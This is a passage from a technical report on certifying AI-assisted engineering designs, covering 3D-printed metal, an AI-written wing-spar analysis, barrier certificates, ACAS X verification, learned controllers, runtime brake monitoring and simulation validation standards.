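Fatigue therefore depends on the local stress peaks that mesh studies and proven bounds handle worst. It also becomes more important as AI systems remove spare metal. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warns in its *Supplemental Document to Certification Memorandum Additive Manufacturing* (2025) that weight-optimised designs may introduce new ways of failing. A part that was once most likely to fail under a single large load could now be more likely to fail from fatigue.

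The 240 MPa also needs a definition, because strength varies between batches of alloy. EASA's *Additive Manufacturing* (2024) gives the usual definitions. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material should equal or exceed an A-basis value, and at least 90% should equal or exceed a B-basis value. Without assuming how strength is distributed, an engineer needs 299 samples before the weakest can serve as an A-basis value, and 29 for a B-basis value.

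Whether the design passes can depend on how the 240 MPa yield strength is defined. A 25 × 65 mm arm made of material with exactly that strength starts to yield under 431 kg, while the reliability target worked out earlier required the average arm to hold 482 kg. If 240 MPa is the average strength, the design misses that target. If 99% of the material exceeds 240 MPa, and the strength of such arms has the standard deviation of 50 kg assumed for that target, the average arm holds about 547 kg and the design meets it.

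### 3D-printed metal

AI systems often propose shapes that only a 3D printer can make. A printer creates the metal and the shape at the same time, so nobody can test the finished metal before making the part. The metal's strength may depend on layer direction, wall thickness, position inside the printer and the particular machine, so it can vary within a single part.

Suppose the hoist's printed arm is 15% weaker across its layers than along them. If the main stress runs across the layers, the arm's strength falls from 240 to 204 MPa and its safety factor from 1.59 to 1.35, which is too low to pass. The same design may pass if the workshop prints it on its side. The certificate therefore has to specify the printing direction as well as the shape. EASA advises establishing a strength for each direction or using the lowest value throughout.

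One way to check a printed part's strength is to print small test bars next to it and break them. The US Aerospace Industries Association's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025) advises using such bars to verify that the process is stable. It also asks for data on crack growth and toughness, particularly for parts whose failure would be serious. But a solid bar may not represent a thin wall or a rough inner surface that no tool can reach. EASA wants evidence that the bars represent the part, and for complex parts it also expects tests on larger pieces, depending on how critical the part is. It singles out mathematically optimised structures with internal features that inspectors may be unable to see.

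Industry mainly lacks experience with printed parts. AIA contrasts printing with older methods of cutting metal, which industry has been improving for more than 70 years, and calls repeatability from one part to the next a significant challenge. EASA's 2024 policy covered only printed parts of low or no criticality. For the most critical parts, the agency expects regulators to be reluctant at first to accept even a design with backup load paths if all of those paths are printed. One flaw in the printing process could presumably weaken them all.

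### An AI-assisted wing spar

Tan's analysis is one of the few that record, step by step, what an AI did and what justified accepting its work. Tan analysed a 2.4 m aluminium wing spar, fixed at one end like the hoist's arm, with four holes to save weight and three stiffeners. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units of work and assigned each to one of six arrangements before the run began.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What releases the result | Units in the study |
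|---|---|---|---|
| A | Produces it | A fixed, repeatable check | 1 (the program that draws the spar) |
| B | Produces it | A statistical test calibrated on many similar jobs | 0 |
| C, assist | Gives advice | An authorised person, who produces the result | 6 (including whether the mesh is adequate) |
| C, adjudicate | Writes a draft | An authorised person, who accepts or rejects it | 4 (including the acceptance criteria) |
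| D | Nothing | An established software tool | 6 (including meshing and solving) |
| E | Nothing | Work without AI, usually by people | 0 |

The arrangements give different kinds of guarantee, so their letters don't rank them. Arrangement B needs a steady supply of similar jobs, which a single spar doesn't provide.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the drawing program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checking software or to an engineer's reference version. The checker ran the program, reloaded the resulting shape in a fresh process and made 23 checks, allowing positions to differ by at most a thousandth of a millimetre. The shape passed all 23 at the first attempt. One success doesn't show how reliable the model is. More important evidence is that the checker had earlier rejected 15 deliberately spoiled versions, including one with a hole moved by 1 mm and one with a hole radius of 59 mm instead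 of 60 mm.

After that, ordinary software did the calculations. A separate program checked the supports and loads in all 21 input files before the solver ran, which guards against some of the setup errors that a mesh study can't detect.

Tan had set the convergence rule in advance. Between the medium and fine meshes, the tip movement and buckling loads could change by at most 1% of their fine-mesh values, and the stresses by at most 5%. The tip movement changed by 0.009% and the buckling loads by about 0.1%. The spar would buckle at 4.8 times the reference load in one direction and 12 times in the other. The required minimum was 1.5 times, so the spar passed the buckling test.

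The stress results were mixed. In the web, the upright plate of the spar, the highest stress rose from 177.5 to 183.9 MPa, a difference of 3.5% of the fine-mesh value. In the stiffeners it rose from 98 to 118 MPa (16%), and in the flanges, the plates along the top and bottom, from 183 to 247 MPa (26%). The rule excluded the area near the clamped end, where a misleading peak was likely, but the highest remaining stress was unexpectedly at the other end, in a corner where the model applied the load.

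The flange stress was still only 53% of the metal's yield strength, which has an A-basis value of 469 MPa. The evaluation software did not pass any of the four stress criteria, because the rule required the stress to be converged as well as low, so the criteria were left to human judgement. A later check of the flange away from both ends found that the stress changed by only 0.2%, so the convergence problem there was probably local. The stress in the stiffeners still changed by 13% when the areas next to the flanges were left out.

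Tan kept the rule, recorded the stress criteria as unresolved and deferred a better model to a new version, so the study did not conclude that the spar was strong enough. An experienced engineer might well have accepted the spar on these figures, since a local stress peak in a ductile metal rarely decides whether a part survives a single load. But if engineers can relax a rule after seeing the result, they could also accept a bad design.

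An earlier run of the same analysis shows why the records are useful. Tan reviewed the surviving evidence from that run and found that some checks presented as formal or statistical verification were human decisions that nobody had recorded.

The study has large gaps. One person set the criteria, made the judgements and reviewed the work, and the solver ran each case only once. The criteria covered stress and buckling but not fatigue, and the buckling calculation assumed a perfectly shaped spar. Nobody built the spar or tested it under load, and Tan doesn't claim that it is certified or structurally safe. Tan also didn't compare the time or cost with ordinary engineering work.

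## Proving that a machine under program control stays within physical limits

The hoist's hook can hit the end stop even when the arm is strong enough and the program calculates every braking distance correctly, because the brake may not grip at once. In the earlier example, the program applied the brake 145 mm from the end stop, which leaves a 20 mm gap if the brake grips immediately. If the brake takes 0.1 s to grip, a hook moving at 500 mm/s travels 50 mm before it starts to slow, and it hits the end stop at about 245 mm/s.

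Engineers call a machine like the hoist a hybrid system because its state changes in two ways. The program changes it in steps, for example by switching from driving to braking. Between steps, the hook's position and speed change continuously, following equations of motion. A proof about the program covers only the steps, and a calculation of the motion usually assumes the motor or brake does the same thing throughout.

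Accidents can depend on how the program and the machine interact. If the program reads the hook's position every 0.05 s, a hook at full speed moves 25 mm between readings. A program that should brake 200 mm from the end stop could read 201 mm and then 176 mm, so it would start braking 24 mm late.

Nobody can test every combination of position, speed and timing. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) also points out that no general procedure decides whether a hybrid system is safe, even if everything in it moves at constant speed between switches. Engineers therefore need a separate argument for each machine, and several methods help them find one.

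### How far the hook travels

Let v be the hook's speed, T the delay before the brake grips, and a the rate at which the brake then slows the hook. During the delay the hook travels vT. After that its speed falls steadily to zero over v/a seconds, averaging v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

d = vT + v²/(2a)

At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the hook travels 0.05 m during the delay and 0.125 m while braking, for a total of 0.175 m. The delay has to include both the longest wait for the next position reading and the brake's response time. If the brake command is due when the hook is 0.20 m from the end stop, the hook stops 25 mm short of it, which meets the specified gap of 20 mm.

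If wear reduces the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 m, and the hook hits the end stop at about 0.32 m/s. The program is unchanged and the proof contains no mistake, but one of the proof's assumptions is no longer true. A loss of only about 4% of the deceleration is enough to break the specification, because the gap shrinks below 20 mm once the deceleration drops below 0.96 m/s².

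### Barrier certificates

The hoist's stopping distance has a simple formula, but most machines don't have one. A barrier certificate gives the same kind of guarantee without anyone having to solve the equations of motion. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the machine. Taheri and colleagues give these conditions for a machine that moves continuously:

1. B is zero or negative in every state where the machine can start.
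2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, the machine's motion makes it fall.

Suppose a machine that meets these conditions reached an unsafe state. B would have started at or below zero and ended above it. Since B changes continuously, there would be a last moment when it was zero before it became positive, and at that moment it could not have been falling. This contradicts the third condition, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

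For the hoist, let x be the hook's distance from the end stop and s the time left until the brake grips. In metres and seconds, with a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², a suitable function for the braking phase is

B = vs + v²/2 + 0.02 − x

This is the distance the hook still needs, plus the 20 mm gap, minus the distance it has left.

When the hook passes the 0.20 m mark at up to 0.5 m/s, B is at most 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.005, so the first condition holds. In an unsafe state, x is less than 0.02 and the terms in v can't be negative, so B is positive and the second condition holds.

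During the delay, vs and x both fall at the rate v, so their changes cancel and B stays constant. Once the brake grips, v²/2 falls at the rate va, which is at least v, the rate at which x falls, so B falls or stays constant. The third condition as stated doesn't allow B to stay constant at zero. But it is also enough that B never rises in any state, because then B can't become positive if it starts at or below zero.

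With the worn brake, v²/2 falls at a rate of only v/2, so B rises while the hook brakes, and the third condition fails. Replacing v²/2 with v², the right braking distance for the worn brake, repairs that condition, but B then starts at 0.12 and the first condition fails. To satisfy all three, the hoist has to brake earlier or move more slowly.

The check also shows that the proof depends on how the load affects the hook's speed. If a heavy load made the hook move faster during the delay, B would rise, so the world model has to rule out or limit this effect.

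### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate shows that a machine avoids certain states, but not that it finishes its task. To prove that the machine settles at its target, engineers use a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that Ammann relies on for neural networks. The function must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For machines whose state changes in discrete steps, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to reduce the function's value by at least a fixed fraction.

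Suppose the hoist's program moves the hook towards a target and removes 10% of the remaining error in each cycle. If V is the square of the error, it falls by 19% per cycle (0.9² = 0.81), so the hook settles on the target. V also works as a barrier, because it never rises above its starting value. The hook therefore can't hit an end stop that is further from the target than its starting point.

Li and colleagues extend the method to disturbances of limited size. If jerks from the load can add at most 10 mm² to V in a cycle, the 19% reduction outweighs them whenever V is above 10/0.19, or about 53 mm². A hook that starts within 7.3 mm of its target therefore stays within 7.3 mm, even if the jerks never stop.

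### Reachability analysis

Another method starts from the possible initial states and calculates forward. For each moment, it computes a set that contains every state the machine could then be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period covered.

Suppose the hoist's speed is between 0.45 and 0.50 m/s, the delay between 0.05 and 0.10 s, and the deceleration between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s². When the brake grips, the hook is between 0.150 and 0.178 m from the end stop. A tenth of a second later, it is between 0.105 and 0.139 m away and moving at between 0.33 and 0.40 m/s. Continuing in this way, the software finds that the hook stops between 0.025 and 0.093 m from the end stop. This result covers every combination of speed, delay and deceleration within these ranges. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates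 for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* that the number of simulations needed for similar coverage grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

The computed sets usually include some states that can't occur, just as the range calculated earlier for x − x included impossible values. Over many steps, these extra states can accumulate until the sets are too large to be useful. This hardly matters for a stop that takes less than a second, but for a machine that runs all day, the engineer needs a barrier certificate or a proof that the set eventually stops growing.

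### A logic for programs and motion, and the ACAS X study

Differential dynamic logic extends the {P} C {Q} notation from programs to machines. Its typical formula is

p → [α]q

which means that if p holds at the start, q holds after every possible run of α. Here α can contain program steps, free choices by a person and differential equations for motion, and it can repeat any number of times. For the hoist, α would be "read the position, choose to drive or brake, move for up to 0.05 s, and repeat". As with an ordinary program, the proof needs an invariant, but this one has to survive the motion as well as the program's steps. "B is at most zero" is an invariant of this kind for the braking phase. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks such proofs.

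*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) applied the logic to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to keep the two from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

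ACAS X bases its advice on a huge table of scores, which a computer produced by optimisation with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table resembles Worden's multiplier in that nobody can reason directly from its entries. Jeannin and colleagues instead used formulas to describe the reachable set, which is everywhere an aircraft could be at each later moment if its pilot followed a given piece of advice in any permitted way. From this they derived the regions in which the advice is safe, proved them correct in KeYmaera X, and compared the table with them.

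Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 knots, and ACAS X issues one pilot an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model allows five seconds for the pilot to react and then assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. After reacting, the pilot needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. In those 10.6 seconds, the aircraft close by about 17,800 feet. The required separation adds 500 feet, so the advisory is safe only if the aircraft are at least 18,300 feet apart, or about three nautical miles, when the pilot receives it.

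The researchers checked the advice that the ACAS X table stores for all 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They found cases in which the advice conflicted with the safety theorem. They derived separate conditions for advice that is acceptable only because ACAS X can correct it later, and by using these they also found unexpected behaviour.

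A conflict doesn't prove that the aircraft would collide, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The designers had also accepted some risk to reduce needless alarms. But the conflicts gave them specific cases to examine, which a statement about the table's average performance would not have done.

Where the advice did meet the conditions, the guarantee depended on the model's assumptions that both aircraft's positions and speeds were known exactly and that the other aircraft kept flying straight. The comparison also covered only the stored combinations, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight.

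Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption of straight flight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may do anything within stated limits, including making matters worse, and proved under what conditions the first pilot can avoid a collision. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

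The safe regions in the ACAS X proof come in two versions, one easier to prove correct and the other easier to compare with the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety theorem over from the first to the second with little extra work. Engineers could do the same when an AI system rewrites part of a certified model. Outside aviation, researchers have used the logic for the European Train Control System, cars and mobile robots, according to *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020).

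### Certifying a learned controller

An AI system might give the hoist a neural network as its controller instead of an ordinary program. The network takes in the hook's position and speed and outputs a motor command. Even if nobody can explain why it outputs a particular command, the network is a mathematical function, so an engineer can insert it into the equations of motion and look for a certificate for the whole machine.

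Proposing a certificate and checking it are separate steps. An AI system proposes a function B, and sometimes the controller too. Software first tests the conditions on a sample of states (5,000 in the work of Taheri and colleagues), which quickly eliminates most bad proposals. A checker then tries to prove the conditions for all states. If it finds a state that violates one, the AI receives that state as feedback and tries again. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that a learned certificate carries no guarantee before the check, because the network only approximates the required function.

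To cover infinitely many states, the checker described by Li and colleagues takes a box of them and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is positive, every state in the box passes. If not, the checker splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, where its estimates are tighter.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with triangular pieces. The method confirmed a certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under three minutes, while a general-purpose solver timed out on the same problem. Another case took 36 minutes and about three million pieces on a modest graphics card.

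A control barrier function certifies that in every state inside the safe region, some permitted command keeps the machine there. It doesn't show that a particular controller gives such a command. An engineer who wants to certify a hoist as built has to check the function against the hoist's actual controller, or add a filter that blocks any command that wouldn't keep the hoist in the safe region.

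*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks the actual control rule. In one example, two quantities start within 0.6 of zero, and the machine must never enter a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The AI proposed a control rule and a barrier, which was a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The starting states lie inside the circle, and the disc lies outside it, since the disc's nearest point is 1.83 from the origin. Automatic solvers confirmed both facts and that the commands stay within their limits.

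The last condition was that the machine moves inwards at every point of the circle. The equations contain a cosine, which two of the four solvers don't support. A third supports cosines only when every quantity has fixed limits, which isn't the case here, and the fourth ran out of time. The AI then wrote a proof in Lean, and the proof checker accepted its third attempt. As in the best software projects, the AI could change the proof but not the statement it had to prove.

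### Results from 2025 and 2026

The difficulty of the check depends largely on the machine's dimension, which is the number of quantities that describe its state. The main results so far are for small machines described by equations and involve no hardware.

| Study | Systems | Certified | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | 100, with 1 to 8 dimensions | 90 with Claude Sonnet 4, 46 with ChatGPT-4o | A single prompt without feedback solved only 41 and 17 |
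| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 13, with 2 to 9 dimensions | All 13, in ten runs each | The simplest network failed every run on one two-dimensional system |
| Cao and colleagues | 105, of which 25 have 5 or more dimensions | 81 | 24 unresolved, including 6 of the 14 newly constructed systems |

A failure in this table means nobody found a certificate, which doesn't show the machine is unsafe. The designer then has to spend more time or change the design, but the failure doesn't cause a dangerous machine to be certified. The success rates therefore matter less for safety than the strictness of the check.

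Cao and colleagues ran five older tools on the 51 systems that at least one of the tools could handle. The tools certified 19 by their own rules, which in some cases excluded states near the resting point or accepted a small numerical tolerance. Only 11 of the 19 certificates passed without these allowances. The method developed by Cao and colleagues certified 40 of the 51 under the strict rules. Taheri and colleagues replaced some functions with approximations when a solver couldn't handle the originals, so the resulting certificates apply to slightly different equations.

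Checking a certificate can require trusting more software than advocates suggest. The 81 certificates of Cao and colleagues involved 296 conditions. Automatic solvers, which are large programs, settled 253 of them, and Lean's small kernel checked the other 43. When the researchers required Lean proofs for every condition, the AI completed only 64 of the 81 certificates within the time limit. A certifying body can already rely on a small kernel alone, but for fewer machines.

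Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine the search for a barrier certificate with the check that it is valid. They train a neural network on whole sets of states, and arrange the training so that when the error reaches zero, the network is a proven certificate. They succeeded on every test system after choosing a network to suit each one, so a new system might need several attempts. The method also covers only continuous motion without program steps, so it can't handle a hoist that switches between driving and braking unless someone treats each phase separately.

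Proving safety is harder when disturbances are random. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports controllers for four systems, each with a proof that the machine reaches its goal and avoids danger with a probability of at least 95%. That guarantee still allows failure in up to one run in 20, which would make a hoist useless. Some methods avoid the worst-case calculation by running many simulations and bounding the failure rate statistically. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* warns that such a bound may not cover the worst case. Confirming a very low failure rate also requires the same enormous number of trials as in Worden's table.

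The physics model can itself be a neural network. One test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires a proof that a controller stabilises a small drone moving in a vertical plane. The team that proposed the test replaced the drone's equations with a neural network model trained to imitate them, which avoids trigonometric functions. A successful proof then applies to that model, and someone still has to bound how far the model differs from the real drone.

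These methods can handle the hoist, whose state has five dimensions: the hook's position and speed, the angle and speed of the swinging load, and the time until the brake grips. A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, which is more than any system that Taheri and colleagues or Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested.

### Monitoring the assumptions while the machine runs

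The hoist's safety proof assumes that the brake works, but brakes wear out, so engineers can have the hoist test that assumption during use. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds on ModelPlex, a method that derives such tests from a verified model and proves them correct. The monitor compares the machine's state before and after each step and checks whether the model allows that change. If it doesn't, the safety proof no longer applies, and a fallback takes over.

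The fallback's options depend on the kind of violation. If the controller issues a command that the model doesn't allow, the monitor can discard it before it reaches the motor. But by the time the monitor detects a weak brake, the hook is already too close to the end stop.

The hoist's monitor checks that the speed falls by at least 0.1 m/s in the first 0.1 s of braking. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.01 m/s, the measured change can be wrong by up to 0.02 m/s, so the monitor should raise the alarm only when the measured change is below 0.08 m/s. The worn brake slows the hook by 0.05 m/s, which the sensor would show as at most 0.07 m/s, so the monitor always detects the fault. If the change were measured over only 0.05 s, the errors could hide the fault, because the measured change could be as low as 0.03 m/s for a good brake and as high as 0.045 m/s for the worn one.

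When the alarm comes, the hook is 0.1025 m from the end stop and moving at 0.45 m/s. Suppose an emergency brake takes another 0.05 s to grip and raises the total deceleration to 1.5 m/s². The hook then stops just over 20 mm from the end stop, so the hoist barely meets its specification. It would fail with a slightly slower sensor or emergency brake. The emergency brake also has to be independent of the main one, or the same wear could disable both.

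The monitor is also a program, and its mathematical conditions use exact numbers, while the processor rounds them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns ModelPlex conditions into machine code with a proof that the code preserves their guarantees. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for certificates that would cover the main controller, monitor and backup controller together, including the time needed to switch between controllers.

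Brakes usually wear gradually, so the monitor can detect the wear before an emergency by recording the deceleration on every ordinary stop, including those far from the end stop. It can then lower the speed limit as the brake weakens. If the deceleration has fallen to 0.5 m/s², a limit of 0.37 m/s gives a stopping distance of 0.037 + 0.137, or 0.174 m. The hook again stops more than 20 mm from the end stop, but lifts take longer until someone replaces the brake.

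## Testing whether the model of physics is accurate enough

The hoist's proofs and calculations assume that the brake slows the hook by at least 1 m/s², that the wall doesn't move, and that the alloy is as stiff as listed in the supplier's tables. If any of these assumptions is false, the hoist may be unsafe despite its certificate. Engineers therefore have to test the world model and decide how accurate it must be before a simulation can replace a test of the real machine.

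### Checking the software first

Before comparing a simulation with reality, engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly. NASA's standard for models and simulations divides this check into code verification, which checks for programming mistakes, and solution verification, which measures the numerical error in a particular calculation.

To verify the code for the hoist's arm, an analyst could run it on a plain rectangular bar, for which a formula gives the answer, and repeat the test after every software update. A mesh study is one way to verify the solution. NASA also suggests having the program write all its inputs to a log, so that someone can compare them with the intended values. An analyst who uses a commercial package needs to check both the model built with it and the package itself, which people sometimes neglect.

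These checks should come before any comparison with experiments. Suppose a coarse mesh makes the simulated arm 6% too stiff, and the analyst entered an alloy stiffness that is 6% too low. The errors cancel, so the computed sag matches a test of the real arm. If the AI then proposes a shape that the mesh represents better, the mesh error shrinks and no longer cancels the stiffness error, so the computed sag is wrong. In its handbook for applying the standard, NASA (2026) calls it highly risky to validate a model before fully verifying it.

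### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

Suppose the workshop makes the 25 × 65 mm arm, bolts it to a wall and hangs weights from the tip. An engineer measures how much the arm sags and uses a strain gauge, glued to the top surface 50 mm from the wall, to measure how much the metal stretches there. The engineer then calculates the stress from the stretch and the alloy's assumed stiffness. The measurements in this table are invented.

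| Quantity | Predicted | Measured | Difference | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sag under 100 kg | 8.2 mm | 8.7 mm | −0.5 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Sag under 200 kg | 16.3 mm | 17.4 mm | −1.1 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Stress under 200 kg | 106 MPa | 104 MPa | +2 MPa | 3 MPa |

The last column combines the numerical error, the uncertainty in inputs such as the alloy's stiffness, and the measurement error. For the sag under 200 kg, these are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 mm, which combine to √(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.46 mm, if they are independent. ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, VVUQ 20, also accounts for the uncertainties in both the simulation and the data, according to ASME's overview (2026).

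The error in the sag is 2.4 times the combined uncertainty, so the model is probably missing something. The wall plate may be tilting under the load, as a tilt of only 0.06 degrees would lower the tip by 1.1 mm, or the alloy may be about 6% less stiff than assumed. Both effects grow in proportion to the load, so the sag measurements can't distinguish them. But a softer alloy would also stretch more, which would raise the gauge reading to about 113 MPa. The gauge reads 104 MPa, which suggests that the wall plate is tilting.

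Whether the model is accurate enough depends on its use. A slight tilt of the wall plate hardly changes the stress in the arm, so the model may be accurate enough to show that the arm is strong, but it isn't accurate enough to predict the hook's height to within 1 mm. NASA notes that a model can be valid for one output and not for another.

NASA's handbook advises setting the acceptance criteria before the tests, so that the results or a shortage of money can't influence them. At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges of the prediction and the measurement should overlap, but this alone is a weak requirement. If the sag measurement had been uncertain by 2 mm, it would have agreed with the prediction but provided very little evidence that the model was accurate. A criterion such as 99% confidence that the error is below 1% is much harder to meet.

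The engineer could add a tilting wall to the model, then calibrate the model by choosing the tilt that reproduces the sag measured under 200 kg. The calibrated model matches that measurement automatically, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The model also predicts a sag of 8.7 mm under 100 kg, which agrees with a measurement that the engineer didn't use. But a model calibrated with a softer alloy instead of a tilting wall would also predict 8.7 mm, so a test of a different arm would be more informative. NASA recommends keeping some data out of the calibration, because a model can match the data used to adjust it and still give poor results elsewhere.

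Even an accurate model gives uncertain predictions if its inputs are uncertain. Suppose jerks multiply the load on the arm by 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the arm's height has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. The jerks alone would make the stress uncertain by 8%, and the height alone would make it uncertain by 1.5%. Together they make it uncertain by about 8.1%, so measuring the height more precisely would barely help. Measuring the jerks would help if the 0.1 comes from not knowing how large they are. If jerks really vary that much from lift to lift, the arm has to be strong enough for the worst of them.

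### How much evidence a decision needs

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed in 2025) covers simulations like the one of the hoist's arm. It provides a common language, a framework and general guidance. The amount of evidence should depend on what could go wrong. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as VVUQ 40, applies this idea to medical devices. Under VVUQ 40, a model needs more credibility if a decision relies on it more heavily or if a wrong decision would do more harm.

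A worked example in ASME's series uses a simulation to identify the worst-case size of a tibial tray, part of an artificial knee. A laboratory then tests that size for fatigue. The simulation only has to rank the sizes correctly, which is easier than predicting how long a tray will last.

NASA's standard, last revised in March 2024, puts the same two considerations in a matrix. One axis is the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, and the other is the simulation's influence on the decision, from negligible to controlling. A break in the hoist's arm counts as catastrophic because it could kill someone. If the simulation is the only evidence that the arm will hold, its influence is controlling, and the simulation is a clear candidate for all 43 of the standard's requirements. It is also a clear candidate if similar arms have been tested amply but the real one has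 had only limited tests. If the real arm has been tested more in real conditions, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority can decide how much of the standard to apply.

NASA also rates the evidence for a simulation from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, including where its data came from, how sensitive it is to its inputs and how independent its reviewers are. The table shows the levels for validation, with possible equivalents for the hoist.

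| Level | Evidence required | Equivalent for the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | Tests of the finished hoist in its workshop, across all permitted loads and temperatures |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | Tests of the finished arm on a rig |
| 2 | Some important outputs match a representative system | Tests of a similar arm |
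| 1 | The concept suits the problem, without a comparison with measurements | A reasoned choice of beam equations |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | A simulation with no record of why anyone chose it |

NASA advises against combining the factors into one score. An average could hide a missing validation test behind excellent paperwork.

### Designs unlike anything tested

A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions and designs for which it has been shown to be accurate. The invented tests above cover two loads on one arm, presumably at room temperature. Without a strain gauge, the engineer couldn't have told whether the wall tilts or the alloy is soft. Both explanations fit the measured sags, but for an arm 90 mm high under 200 kg, one predicts a sag of 7.3 mm and the other 6.6 mm.

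AI systems make this problem worse because they can change many dimensions at once. Suppose an arm has 20 dimensions, and each has an independent 90% chance of being within the range engineers have tested. The chance that all 20 are within range is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Testing every combination of one low and one high value per dimension would take 2²⁰ arms, which is more than a million. New features are even harder to cover, because tests on solid bars, however many, can't establish whether the model is accurate at the edge of a hole.

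NASA gives its top rating for use only when the proposed use is within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses. A first use can score no higher than level 1 on that factor, however good the software is. An AI that keeps proposing unusual shapes could make almost every analysis a first use.

Engineers certify new shapes, partly because the equations of elasticity apply to each small piece of metal, whatever the overall shape. So they can define part of the domain by local conditions, such as the stress, temperature and radius of a hole, instead of by the overall outline. A test of a small plate with a hole then supports the model for many different arms. NASA's handbook similarly recommends validating models at low levels of assembly, where fewer interactions complicate the results. The wall, the bolts and the joints still need their own tests.

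Another option is to restrict the AI to designs near those already tested, as Chen and colleagues did by searching only blends of 20 glider shapes. This may exclude the best designs. If the AI's unusual arm is much better than a conventional one, building and testing it may be worthwhile, and the results would extend the domain for later arms.

### Columbia and the Crater model

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a formula called Crater, which earlier engineers had fitted to impact tests with debris of about 3 cubic inches. The engineers assessing Columbia estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times as much, and noted in their presentation to managers that this was well outside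 the test data.

Crater predicted that the foam could have penetrated the full depth of the tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the formula had overestimated damage in the earlier tests. The foam had broken the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. Hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

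Crater had been useful for small debris, but the engineers had no evidence that it was accurate for a large piece of foam. They also had no evidence that it would still overestimate the damage, as it had in tests. Correcting for a model's known error assumes that the error stays the same outside the tests. According to NASA, the accident investigation called for the whole agency to improve how it develops, documents and operates models. Better modelling might not have saved the crew, but a prediction of severe damage from a model used outside its tested range was a good reason to get pictures of the wing.

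### Simulating 3D-printed metal

Testing small pieces is less helpful if the workshop prints the arm, because the strength of printed metal can depend on the shape of the part. One possible solution is to simulate the printing as well, to predict the metal's structure and strength at each point.

*Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik et al., 2026) describes how such simulations could become evidence in aviation. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration published it in March 2026, after more than five years of work by a group from government, industry and universities. It gives its authors' views and is not federal policy.

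Regulators already accept structural analysis if test evidence supports it. They do not yet accept models of how a process creates a material and its properties, because neither they nor manufacturers' chief engineers consider these models mature enough. Glaessgen and colleagues want validated simulations to replace some physical tests, while keeping enough tests to support the simulations.

They propose Simulation Maturity Levels for judging whether a simulation is ready for a particular application. The assessment covers eight areas:

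- definition of the application and the model
- range of applicability
- supporting data
- verification
- uncertainty quantification
- validation
- the risk to the part's performance
- documentation

A model can therefore be mature for one purpose but not for another. It might predict how much the hoist's arm will warp as it cools, even though there is no evidence that it can predict when the arm will crack.

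Glaessgen and colleagues judge two kinds of model ready for regular use. One predicts bulk residual stress, the stress that remains in a part after manufacture. The other, CALPHAD, calculates which forms of an alloy are stable at a given composition and temperature. Even these models would need strong supporting evidence to be accepted for certification.

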